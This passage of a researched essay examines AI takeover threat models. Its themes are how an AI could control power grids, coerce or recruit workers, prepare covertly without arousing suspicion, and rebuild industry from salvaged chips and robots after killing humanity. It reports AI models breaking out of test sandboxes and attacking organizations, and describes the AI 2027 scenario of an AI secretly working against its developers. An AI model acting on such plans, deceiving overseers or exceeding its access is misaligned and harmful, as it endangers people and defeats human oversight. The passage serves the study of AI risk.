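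An AI that controlled the right breakers could disconnect homes during a shortage, leaving more power for its own sites. This would work only while crews kept the power plants running and nobody went to the substations to reconnect the homes.

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They had spent months preparing, starting with emails that carried malicious software, and had stolen the passwords they needed. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, describe operators watching helplessly as the intruders moved cursors across their screens and shut down substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the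 Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) lists 30 disconnected substations at one of the companies, and CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) puts the total for all three at more than 50. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

The intruders also tried to stop the companies from recovering. They locked operators out, wiped computers and disabled equipment that carried commands to the substations. This made the control rooms much less useful, but the breakers still worked. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* explains that operators had to restore the substations by hand on site. By doing so, they took back the control of the switches that the intruders had gained through remote access. The blackout lasted less than six hours in most places.

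Sobczak and Behr report that the worst-hit companies spent months in "manual mode" after the attack because they could not trust their networks. SANS and E-ISAC nevertheless rate the attack's effect on the whole power system as low, since it affected a small share of Ukraine's consumers for a short time.

A stronger attacker could do longer-lasting damage. In 2007, a US government test called Aurora showed that a remote attack can physically destroy a generator, which can't be fixed by closing a switch. Attacks on hundreds of companies at once would also leave each with fewer outside crews to call on. A Ukrainian security specialist told Sobczak and Behr that the 2015 attack looked like a demonstration, and that attackers who wanted to cause harm would have picked completely different targets. All this makes long blackouts more plausible, but a destroyed generator can't supply an AI's data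 center either. To keep the electricity for itself, an AI would have to get the crews to work for it or keep them out of the substations, as the new wall in front of the breakers does in the composite story.

When Lee asked an expert for the most important recent cases of hackers causing trouble in the physical world, the expert named the attack in Ukraine, the computer worm that slowed Iran's uranium enrichment in 2010, and the ransomware attack that stopped a major US fuel pipeline for a few days in 2021. Lee concluded that such attacks would still be only a nuisance if AI made them 100 times as common and 10 times as damaging. Three attacks in about fifteen years would then become twenty a year, and one like Ukraine's might cut off two million customers. That would be much worse than a nuisance, especially in winter, but people would still control the grid.

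### What AI systems had done by late 2026

People carried out all three of those attacks, but AI systems have also broken into other organizations' computers without anyone telling them to leave their test environments. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organizations. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the change in October after a series of incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists sandboxes (isolated computing environments) among the company's precautions during research.

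These incidents make it more credible that an AI could enter systems it has no permission to use, which is one part of step 3. They also resemble the AI's escape from confinement early in Bostrom's covert phase. They are weaker evidence for step 1, because a system can break out to complete a test without having a lasting goal of acquiring land or energy. Steps 2 and 4 need different evidence. An agent inside another company's network would still have to find a machine there that could do something useful, and keep it working.

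The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on December 5, warns about people who use AI as a weapon. It states that AI-enabled campaigns have targeted organizations in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence and does not imply that a superintelligence is involved. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that an executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Skinner adds that CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, including some on infrastructure organizations.

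The warning is also relevant to step 3 because it shows that attackers are using AI against the kinds of organizations that run infrastructure. People started these campaigns, so the warning is not evidence about misaligned aims. The activity the FBI describes ranges from scouting a network to stealing data, but does not extend to operating machinery. Someone who breaks into a power company's email or payroll systems may have no access to its breakers. In Ukraine, the attackers needed months to get from the office computers to the control systems.

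AI could shorten the months attackers spend preparing. SANS and E-ISAC judged that the attackers' greatest strength was their ability to study the companies' systems over a long period and then strike several sites together. The FBI now describes AI-enabled attacks that combine many small weaknesses much faster than people can. If the same speed carried over to control systems, a single group could prepare attacks on many grids at once. Repair crews would not reach the substations any faster, so blackouts would probably become larger and longer. Once there, the crews could still regain control of the breakers by hand if the utilities had kept enough workers and working manual controls, but a utility that had replaced its crews with robots run by the same AI would have nobody to send.

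## Why today's AI would stop without human workers

If an AI killed everyone before it had replaced the workers who keep it running, its own computers would soon stop as well.

### Heninger's argument

The researcher Jeffrey Heninger made this case on the blog of AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI. He was answering a line in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Heninger replies that both sides can lose a conflict. He relies on four premises:

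1. AI systems need electricity from an outside grid.
2. People run the grid's power plants, replace the parts that break, and do much of the work of manufacturing replacements.
3. The chips wear out too. Heninger gives a lifetime of about five to seven years for GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation.
4. Making new GPUs takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Only a few companies can do each step, they are far apart, and much of what their engineers know is tacit knowledge, working know-how that they learned on the job and never wrote down.

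He concludes that an AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself. The electricity would fail long before the chips did, but an AI that kept the power on would still have to learn to make chips.

One of the four objections Heninger considers is that a very capable AI could work out how to do all these jobs by itself. He accepts that it might, but says it could be confident only after trying them. If it killed everyone first, it would be risking its future on skills it had never used. Robots with hands as good as a person's would reduce the risk but not remove it, because most people have such hands and still find it hard to learn a skilled trade.

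The AI could instead practice before it attacked. Heninger thinks people would notice, because it seems much easier to tell whether an AI is making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid than whether it is lying about its aims. People might even ask it to show that it could recreate itself, for instance by designing von Neumann probes, hypothetical spacecraft that build copies of themselves, though he calls that an obviously dangerous request. But people would notice the practice only if it looked unusual. If chip companies and utilities had hired the AI to do this work, they would see it working every day and suspect nothing.

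The AI might also enslave or persuade the people who have the skills it needs until it has learned those skills. Heninger thinks this is possible but significantly harder than persuading a small group the AI chose, because all the relevant workers would have to cooperate, wherever they live and whatever they believe.

The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. Heninger answers that the story he criticizes gives the AI long-term goals, and it has to survive to keep pursuing them. An AI without such goals would have less reason to gather resources or kill anyone. He doesn't rule out an AI that would kill people without caring about its own survival, since some people kill others and then themselves.

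Heninger also posted the argument on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI). One commenter objected that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would surely already have made itself independent of humans. That may be true, but then the story has to include the months or years the AI spent doing so.

### The first day

If everyone stopped work at once, the first problem would be in the power grid's control rooms, where operators balance supply with demand and keep the voltage within safe limits. In Greentech Media's *New York's Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live*, a manager at the New York grid operator NYISO describes software that shows tens of thousands of data points, updated every six seconds. Learning to use it takes months.

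Power plants can run unattended for a while. In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, from the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope, a power engineer who signs her work Una estimated how long. The table gives her estimates for plants in the United States and Canada.

| Type of plant | Likely time without staff | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | An alarm that needs an operator every one to three hours; bunkers that hold 8 to 24 hours of coal |
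| Gas, with a steam turbine as well | A day or two | More controls and moving parts than a simple gas turbine |
| Gas, simple turbine | One to three days | Loss of pressure in the pipeline |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Any event that requires an operator to respond |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |

The grid as a whole would fail sooner than most of these plants, because each failure puts more strain on the rest. Una guesses that scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours, and that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24. After a week, only a few abandoned sites would still have power. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants went down within a few hours even though their operators were trying to save them. It took people in the control rooms to isolate an "island" in western New York that still had nearly 6,000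 megawatts, which they later used to restart the grid.

These are an engineer's old, informal guesses. Coal supplied about half of US electricity when she made them and now supplies less than a fifth. Gas has replaced much of it, and gas plants store little or no fuel on site, so the change would not obviously keep the power on longer.

A more recent blackout suggests that modern grids can still collapse quickly. Spain and Portugal lost power on April 28, 2025, while operators were on duty. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control. Power Peak Digest reports that the sudden loss of more than 2.5 gigawatts of mostly wind and solar generation pushed the voltage too high. Crews had restored the Spanish grid by 4 a.m. the next day, although some plants that should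 have been able to start without outside power failed to, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*.

Voltage would be a particular problem if people suddenly died, because factories and trains would stop using electricity. Voltage can spike when demand drops and power plants keep running. *Operating the Power Grid During a Pandemic* (Chen, Bryson and colleagues, 2022) reports that demand in India fell by 25 to 30% during the lockdown of March 2020. New York's operators had to spend the spring of 2020 holding voltage down.

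When the grid failed, a data center would switch to batteries, which typically last minutes, and then to diesel generators, which often have fuel for a day or two. Some of that power would have to run the cooling pumps and fans, because without them densely packed AI chips overheat within minutes and shut down. Many data centers also cool themselves by evaporating water, which usually comes from a public supply that needs electricity for its pumps.

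### Months and years

An AI that kept some power plants running would eventually need more fuel or replacement parts. Una estimates that an average coal plant has enough coal on hand for 45 to 60 days, or for six months or more at reduced output. A nuclear plant can run for about 500 days between refuelings, but refueling requires many specialists. A hydroelectric plant can run as long as it rains and no essential part wears out.

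Storms bring down power lines, and trees grow into them. Wormuth, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics* that substations also need working communications links, so a broken telephone network could cause a blackout in an otherwise healthy grid. In 1918, they note, many towns had their own small grids and could lose power without affecting their neighbors. Today's larger grids need more coordination and more specialized workers. Spare parts would also run short. Utilities order large transformers individually and often wait two years or more for them.

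The chips would probably be the last of these things to run out. Suppose a tenth of an AI's chips failed every year and it had no spares. It would still have half of them after six and a half years, and a tenth after 22 years. If every two years it also found ways to halve the computation each copy of itself needed, it could run more copies each year despite the losses. Those gains would eventually end, because there is a limit to how efficient software can be, but in the meantime replacing chips would be a much less urgent problem than getting electricity.

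### What grid operators did in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic made organizations that run power grids plan for losing some of their workers. The head of operations at NYISO, which runs New York's grid, compares a grid without operators to a plane without pilots in NYISO's *Wes Yeomans on Staying Calm*. On March 23, 2020, 37 people moved into trailers at New York's two control centers and stayed for eight weeks, according to NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026). Thirty-one were grid operators, and the others were managers, caterers and facilities staff.

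During the pandemic, PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, turned its training simulator into a third control room. Chen and colleagues report that a group of its dispatchers lived in isolation for 11 weeks in 2020, and that PJM isolated operators again from December 2020 until March 2021. Some control rooms in Europe also confined their staff completely. In IEEE-USA's *PES Report Ensuring Service Continuity During the Pandemic*, PJM describes arranging housing, meals, laundry, exercise and health care for its operators, and hiring an epidemiologist to review the plans.

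These precautions show that grid operators did not think they could replace their control-room staff quickly. But that staff is small, since 31 people could run the grid for a whole state. They mostly watch screens and give instructions, which an AI might learn to do. The experts who investigated the Iberian blackout want automation to replace manual interventions in the grid, heise online reports. If grid operators follow that advice, they will depend less on control-room staff, even if no AI plans it.

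Field work would be harder to replace. The Los Angeles Times article *How power companies are keeping your lights on during the pandemic* reports that about two-thirds of Southern California Edison's 12,000 employees were working from home in March 2020. The other 4,000 or so included the crews that repair its lines. The two-thirds figure is a rough estimate of how much of a utility's work a program without a body could take over. It is probably too high, because Edison had postponed some maintenance and employees at home could still ask a colleague in the field to look at something.

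During the pandemic, a coal-fired plant in Utah that supplied Los Angeles had 485 people on site, and its spokesman said a skeleton crew could run it for an extended period. The plant had postponed a maintenance shutdown until the next year, which would have brought in 200 more people. So a plant can run with far fewer people for a time, but only by leaving work undone, and the pandemic didn't show what would happen if nobody came back to do that work.

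### When AI would count as self-sufficient

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed the term "self-sufficient AI population" to mark the point at which AI no longer depends on human workers. The term means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Besides keeping the existing computers on, the AIs would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, put up buildings for the chips and build new power stations. Over a longer period they would need new sources of energy and raw materials. They would have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science and technology far beyond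 what people have today.

Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency covers what people have let AIs do as well as what AIs can do. Suppose an AI could run every power plant in the world through robots, but people had kept the job and had not built the robots. If everyone died, the AI might know how to repair a turbine but have no physical means of doing it. That AI would not be self-sufficient, although Cotra allows that it might find a creative way out. She expects such a situation to be brief, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate once AIs could do the work. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay this within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

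A company could keep AI dependent on people by holding back robots, even after the AI had become capable enough to do without people. But it could be hard to tell when AI no longer needs people. Cotra expects a period in which AIs do most of the research, robots do much of the physical work, and nobody is sure how hard it would be to replace the few people who remain.

Her standard is also stricter than some takeover stories require. An AI that could keep a few data centers running for thirty years wouldn't count as self-sufficient, but it might learn the remaining skills in that time.

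### How many people AI needs

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra discussed her idea with Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who doubts that an AI could get enough control over the physical world. They disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient, but they roughly agree on how much it depends on people now. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee said "Yeah."

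Tens of millions would be around 1% of the world's workers. Neither of them calculated the figure, and Cotra said she would like someone to map the whole process and count the people, machines and power plants in it. Whoever did the count would have to decide which people to include. A chip factory needs very pure water, the water plant needs filters, and the people who make the filters need food. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy.

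The number of workers AI depends on is larger if it includes the farmers who feed the miners. But it could also fall faster than expected, because an AI that replaced the miners would no longer need those farmers.

Cotra asked whether a much smaller group might be enough if AI supplied all the expertise. She imagined people without special skills wearing cameras and earpieces, with the AI telling them what to do. Lee agreed that this would become possible well before robots could do everything, if people put up with it, but he thought it would take far more than a thousand people. At one point he suggested tens of millions, and later he said he didn't know whether the number was in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

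Lee's reason was mostly geography. If an essential material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when a machine gets stuck, while other people have to climb telephone poles or pull cables through crawl spaces elsewhere. A robot might do 99% of each job, but the remaining 1% comes up in too many places for a small group to cover. He added that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI wouldn't need people at all, because it could use unreliable robots and keep repairing them.

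The number of workers an AI needs affects how it could get them. Nobody could secretly recruit or threaten tens of millions of people. Once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, Cotra says, a few willing defectors or coerced workers become a serious concern.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Cotra and Lee also disagreed about the last of Heninger's premises. Lee imagined that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind. He thought it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things that the manuals leave out, such as which settings a specific machine needs to avoid a specific fault, and he expected manuals in other industries to have similar gaps.

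Cotra gave two reasons to expect AI to overcome this. Companies may train AI systems to do the specialists' jobs because doing so would be profitable. Future AIs may also be good enough at learning that they can read the textbooks, do a job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questioned how profitable the automation would be. He assumed that chip factories had already automated most of their routine tasks and kept people mainly for when something breaks. Replacing those workers would save some wages, but he wasn't sure it would make a factory run much faster. Collier and Cotra replied that the larger benefit would come from building more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, already can't meet demand from AI companies, and a shortage of trained workers makes it hard to expand in the United States. Lee agreed that more factories would be very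 profitable, but he still wondered whether the obstacle was physical work, which robots might take over, or expertise that is hard to write down.

If the AI would need workers for their expertise, companies have a strong reason to record that expertise. They could put cameras and sensors around their best technicians and train an AI on the data, which would preserve the knowledge that Heninger expects the AI to lose. This is more likely at a leading chip factory than at an obscure supplier, where automation might save only a few salaries, but losing one supplier could still stop production.

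An AI could try to rediscover unrecorded know-how by trial and error. A commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* doubts that any human know-how would be beyond an AI that could see and handle things as well as people do. But the AI would have to do this while its existing chips wore out, and each failed batch would use up materials that nobody was delivering any more. Lee's estimate of decades is for human engineers. A superintelligence might work out why a batch failed much faster than they could, but it would have to wait just as long for the batch to finish.

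### Keeping one data center running

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in an online discussion that critics exaggerate how soon an AI would lose power. He wrote that the electrical infrastructure would last quite a while without people, because most electricity use would stop. Solar panels need little attention, and he thought that nuclear and hydroelectric plants could run by themselves for weeks or months. The AI could also shut down the rest of the grid in an orderly way. It would need only one working site to start from, and Gwern's example was a data center that Amazon had connected directly to a nuclear plant.

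Una also expects hydroelectric plants to last for weeks, but the nuclear operators she asked expected theirs to last a few days to a week. Gwern also mentions radioisotope generators, which turn the heat of decaying plutonium into electricity and can run for decades. But the one on NASA's Curiosity rover produced about 110 watts when new, and a single high-end AI chip can use 1,000. Low demand would save fuel, but the operators in New York found that it can also destabilize the grid unless someone manages the voltage. An AI that already controlled the grid's software might be able to manage the voltage, so Gwern's orderly shutdown is more plausible than a grid that keeps going.

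Solar power is his best example. At an average of 40 watts per square meter, a 10-megawatt data center would need about a quarter of a square kilometer of panels, plus batteries for the night. A data center that size would run several thousand AI chips. Most existing solar farms would need changes, because they usually disconnect when the grid fails. Someone would have to install equipment that lets the panels and batteries supply the data center without the grid before the people were gone.

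Gwern also disputes how soon the chips would run out. He expects semiconductors to last for decades, especially if unused, and millions of new ones would be sitting in warehouses and shipping containers. Heninger's figure of five to seven years may be closer for chips under constant heavy use, but owners also retire working chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, and an AI that couldn't buy newer chips would keep the old ones.

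The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected to Heninger's method in a comment on AI Impacts. He agreed that an AI would need the Earth to stay livable for people for some time, and said the interesting question was how long. But he thought Heninger had listed obstacles without trying to solve them, whereas an AI in that position would try. He suggested imagining a person with as much influence as companies might soon give an AI, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, and asking what that person could do to help an AI keep running without people.

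A finance chief could approve solar panels and batteries for a data center, a large stock of spare chips, and a pilot project with repair robots. Each purchase would look like sensible protection against blackouts and shortages. None of them would replace the chip industry, but together they could extend the time an AI could run without human workers from a day to several years.

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from picturing different AIs. Heninger's timeline applies to an AI that attacks in today's world. Gwern and Byrnes imagine one that prepares first and relies on existing equipment until it can make its own. Whether it could rebuild an industry from a few surviving machines is a separate question.

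Yudkowsky, whose line Heninger was answering, agrees that today's AI depends on human workers. In an online discussion of his nanotechnology scenario, someone suggested that he talk about engineered pandemics instead, because they would sound less like science fiction. He replied that a pandemic couldn't replace nanotechnology in his argument, since a superintelligence would need its own manufacturing before it made sense to kill the people keeping its computers on. Unlike Heninger, he expects a superintelligence to get that manufacturing quickly, by redesigning living cells.

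### What the dependence rules out

An AI that has long-term aims and understands its own situation would not kill everyone while it still needed people. This rules out stories in which such an AI escapes from a laboratory, releases a plague and takes over the empty world with no machines ready to maintain it.

A less careful AI might destroy humanity anyway. One commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* compares this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. The commenter imagines a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 program instructed to destroy humanity, that plays the part of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences. It does enormous damage, and when it later needs maintenance, no one answers its calls. Such an AI could be much weaker than a superintelligence, so it could arrive sooner.

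The LessWrong post *One Does Not Simply Replace the Humans* argues, more hopefully, that an AI that wanted to survive would do better to cooperate with people, and that building machines to replace them would take so long that other AIs would appear in the meantime. People give the most resources to the AIs most useful to them, so the author expects most of these AIs to side with humans. One commenter replied that an unfriendly AI would also cooperate while that was useful, and would reconsider at every step whether it could stop. Both could be right about the early years, when friendly and unfriendly AIs would behave much the same.

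An AI could also take control without killing anyone. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could effectively take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical work. Power plant crews would then have some leverage, since they could switch off the electricity. But that would probably also cut power to their own homes and hospitals, and a crew that walked out alone would achieve little if the AI could draw power from somewhere else.

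## Restarting from salvaged machines

Steven Byrnes faulted Heninger for listing obstacles without trying to solve them. He has suggested that if everyone died, an AI could get around most of these obstacles by using the machines people left behind to keep itself running and rebuild industry.

### One chip, one panel and two robots

Byrnes described restarting from salvaged machines in the comments on his post *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). The post is about a scenario in which a small team's AI goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little hardware. One commenter objected that even a superintelligence would depend on human industry for a while, because its robots and computers would stop working within weeks or months without civilization. Nanotechnology might free it from long supply chains, but the commenter thought it would take at least a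 year of real-world experiments to develop.

Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth drops dead at once, leaving one AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots. They can salvage more chips and solar panels to run more copies of the AI, and build more robots from scrap. Byrnes asked what exactly would break in weeks or months.

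Byrnes didn't think much of the AI's hardware would break. Solar cells can work for 30 years, and GPUs reportedly last for decades. The AI would take good care of them because it couldn't make more. It could find GPUs in the houses on the street and, Byrnes guessed, hundreds of millions more in data centers. If one of its two robots broke, the other could repair it. He also mentioned that students had built fingerless robots for $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control. These robots show that a capable controller can do a lot with crude hardware, although making a gearbox is much harder than making coffee.

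The commenter answered that the power plants would fail and leave the AI without electricity within two weeks. Byrnes pointed out that he had included the solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need the grid. He expected that a skilled engineer could run a chip off-grid from ordinary home panels, using car batteries, wires and the panels' own electronics. The commenter, who had missed this part of the story, agreed that an AI with its own power supply could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

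Byrnes and the commenter both accepted that losing the grid would not be enough to stop such an AI, but they disagreed about how long rebuilding would take. The commenter had earlier guessed that AIs that had not first automated the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots. Byrnes has written elsewhere that rebuilding would take decades.

Byrnes said that the AI would have all the time in the world. Its chips would wear out, however. If it collected 100 million of them and lost a tenth every year, it would still have about 4 million after 30 years, but the last one would fail after about 175. If careful handling cut the losses to 2% a year, more than 200,000 would still work after 300 years, but none would after 3,000. The AI could therefore take decades, but not as long as the commenter's longer estimates.

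Both also took for granted that one chip could run a copy of the AI and that two robots could build a third.

### When robots built from scrap would multiply

Neither of them worked out how durable the robots would have to be. A simple condition, which does not come from their exchange, gives a rough answer. Suppose a robot lasts *L* months before it is beyond repair, needs *B* months to build another, and a share *q* of the new robots work. Over its lifetime it builds *L*/*B* robots, and *qL*/*B* of them work. The number of robots grows only if

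*qL*/*B* > 1.

If robots last 12 months, take 3 months to build, and half of the new ones work, each leaves two working successors. Their number would double about every eight months, so two robots would become a thousand in a little over six years. If they last only 6 months and take 6 months to build, each leaves half a successor on average, and their number would halve about every eight months. Starting with a thousand robots would only delay the loss of the last one by a few years, unless the AI used that time to make them last longer or build faster.

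The first case has a smaller margin than it seems to. If the robots spent half their time collecting chips and putting up solar panels, each new robot would take 6 months instead of 3, and their number would stop growing. If breakdowns came at random, an AI that started with two robots would also have about a one in four chance of losing them all before their number grew large. Starting with ten robots would reduce that chance to about one in a thousand.

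Turyshev (2026) does the same arithmetic for space settlements in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, calculating how long a settlement would take to build up its equipment while some of it wears out. With 3,000 tonnes of new equipment a year, wear extends the job from 9 years to about 13. With 1,000 tonnes a year, the settlement never reaches its target. Turyshev also notes that structural material can't replace a missing sensor. Likewise, scrap steel couldn't replace a robot's force sensor, so the AI would have to find or make enough of every essential part.

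Nobody has measured *L*, *B* or *q* for robots built from scrap. In the conversation with Cotra, Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because its elbow motor has worn out. An AI that could replace it with a motor from an abandoned power tool could use the robot for much longer. Repairs might therefore matter more than building quickly, at least while the spare motors lasted.

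In *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View*, Gitik (2018) calls a set of machines a "seed" if it can build a whole colony, taking other machines apart if necessary. In these terms, Byrnes thinks one AI with a chip, a panel and two robots could be a seed for an industrial economy. Some colonies have no seed smaller than the whole colony, and Gitik's method for finding the best seed requires knowing what every combination of machines can build.

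### Whether each robot would be worse than the last

Byrnes had told an earlier version of the story in the comments on Alexey Turchin's post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. Turchin argued that an AI wanting to rule a world without people would need robots that could run industry by themselves. In Byrnes's version, the AI has only one robot, which builds a crude second one from car parts. Those two build a third and a fourth, the four become eight, and so on.

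One commenter suspected that each new robot would be less reliable and less precise than the one that built it, and that the work would wear out the original. Suppose the share of new robots that worked started at half, as in the first case above, but fell by a fifth with every generation. Two robots would become about eight after four generations, and then their number would fall.

Some theory supports this worry. In *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011) rank machines by their ability to produce further machines. They prove that a machine's descendants usually have a lower rank than the machine itself. But they also prove that there is a threshold, an idea that goes back to von Neumann, who thought that sufficiently complicated machines could build others as capable as themselves.

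An AI would have some ways to avoid the decline. Its designs and skills are software, which it can copy without errors. It could measure each part and throw away the bad ones, or leave the most delicate work to the factory-made robots. Crude tools can also make more precise ones, as machinists have long done by working three rough plates against one another in turn to make very flat surfaces. But all this takes time and would increase *B*.

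*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes work towards robots that can grow by consuming other robots. But an AI that salvaged cars and washing machines would have to combine parts not designed to fit together.

Another commenter agreed that a single robot would probably fail and asked how many would be enough, noting that one factory might contain a thousand. They also complained that Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, started a nuclear war before it could build its own robots and so damaged the factories it needed. What an AI could salvage would depend partly on how it killed people, since an engineered plague would leave the machines intact.

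### How many chips each copy would need

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes himself wrote that the story "basically falls apart" if an AI needs 10,000 high-end GPUs to control each robot. He thinks the real number is much lower. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end GPU of the time, could run an AI as capable as von Neumann at human speed. He reasons that 10¹⁴ operations per second should be more than enough to do what a human brain does, and the 4090 can do almost that many.

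Other estimates allow for much higher numbers. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. The table converts these figures into RTX 4090s, assuming each uses 450 watts and solar panels average 40 watts per square meter.

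| GPUs per copy | Basis | Solar panels per copy | Copies that 100 million GPUs could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Byrnes's guess | 11 square meters | 100 million |
| 12 | 10¹⁵ operations per second | 135 square meters | 8 million |
| 10,000 | Byrnes's story falls apart | 11 hectares | 10,000 |
| 12 million | 10²¹ operations per second | 135 square kilometers | 8 |

Even at 10,000 GPUs per copy, the salvaged hardware could in principle run thousands of copies of a von Neumann-level AI. But an AI with two robots couldn't reach that number, because adding one copy would mean moving and connecting 10,000 GPUs and putting up 11 hectares of solar panels. It would have to start with a working data center that had its own power supply. Byrnes notes that one copy might control several robots if simpler software handled routine movements, so each robot would require fewer GPUs.

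Memory could also be a problem. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information. In June 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. He did not change his overall probabilities. But an RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so an AI that needed quick access to all 100 would need five of these cards. The researcher Jacob Cannell argues that training such an AI would take about 1,000 GPUs, mainly for memory. The AI in the story has already been trained, but rebuilding an industry would require it to keep learning.

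Byrnes's estimate is also for an AI with human-level abilities, about three years after people have learned to build one. A superintelligence might need far more hardware, especially if it was the first of its kind and nobody had made it efficient yet. If it filled a large data center, it would have to keep that data center running or leave the rebuilding, its hardest engineering work, to smaller and much less capable copies.

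### Making chips before the old ones run out

Salvage would let the AI put off making chips, which Turchin considers the main difficulty in having robots build robots. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) describes a similar shortcut for machines that copy themselves in space. They are much easier to design if the electronics come from Earth, because making chips takes heavy, high-tech equipment. But a growing industry soon needs huge amounts of electronics. An AI relying on salvage would have the same problem, with no outside supplier to send more.

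One commenter on Turchin's post expected the robots and solar panels to wear out long before the AI could make new chips or panels. Byrnes was less worried about the panels, because they last for decades and there are many kinds, some of which are probably much simpler to make than chips. He also thought that today's chip industry makes chips seem harder to make than they have to be. Companies accept a very complicated supply chain because they want large numbers of cheap chips. An AI might choose a slower, more expensive but simpler method.

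Byrnes gives the example of electron-beam lithography. The most advanced chip factories use extreme ultraviolet light to print a pattern onto a silicon wafer, which takes some of the most complicated machines in the world. An electron beam instead draws the pattern bit by bit. Byrnes says that it can draw finer details and that the equipment is far easier to build, but that it is extremely slow. He suggests that an AI could make up for this with millions of machines in warehouses covering square kilometers.

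The AI might need far fewer machines if it only had to replace chips that failed. Suppose it ran 10,000 copies on one GPU each and lost a tenth of the GPUs every year. It would need 1,000 new GPUs a year, which 84 electron-beam machines could make if each finished one a month. But if each copy needed 10,000 GPUs, the AI would need more than 800,000 machines. The number of chips per copy therefore affects both how the AI could start and how hard it would be to keep going.

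Besides drawing a chip's pattern, the AI would have to purify silicon, grow crystals, deposit and etch many thin layers, and produce very pure chemicals. It could salvage equipment for some of these steps, including the electron-beam machines that many research laboratories have, but it would have to learn to use and repair all of it. Byrnes grants that it would be a long while before the AI could run a semiconductor supply chain by itself. He expects it to succeed eventually but hasn't worked out the steps.

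Even if a restart from salvage is possible, the commenters on Turchin's post generally agreed that an AI would be safer becoming self-sufficient first. Waiting is also risky, though, because people might discover the AI's plans or build a rival.

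## Robots that build robots

An AI that waited might not have to work in secret to become independent of humans. Robots that could replace workers would be worth a lot of money, so companies and governments might build an automated economy and put an AI in charge of it. The AI would only have to keep their trust until it no longer needed them.

### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has the most detailed version of this plot. In one of its two endings, the AI takes over, and people authorize nearly everything it needs to do so. By October 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has signs that its best AI, Agent-4, is secretly working against it. But a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests.

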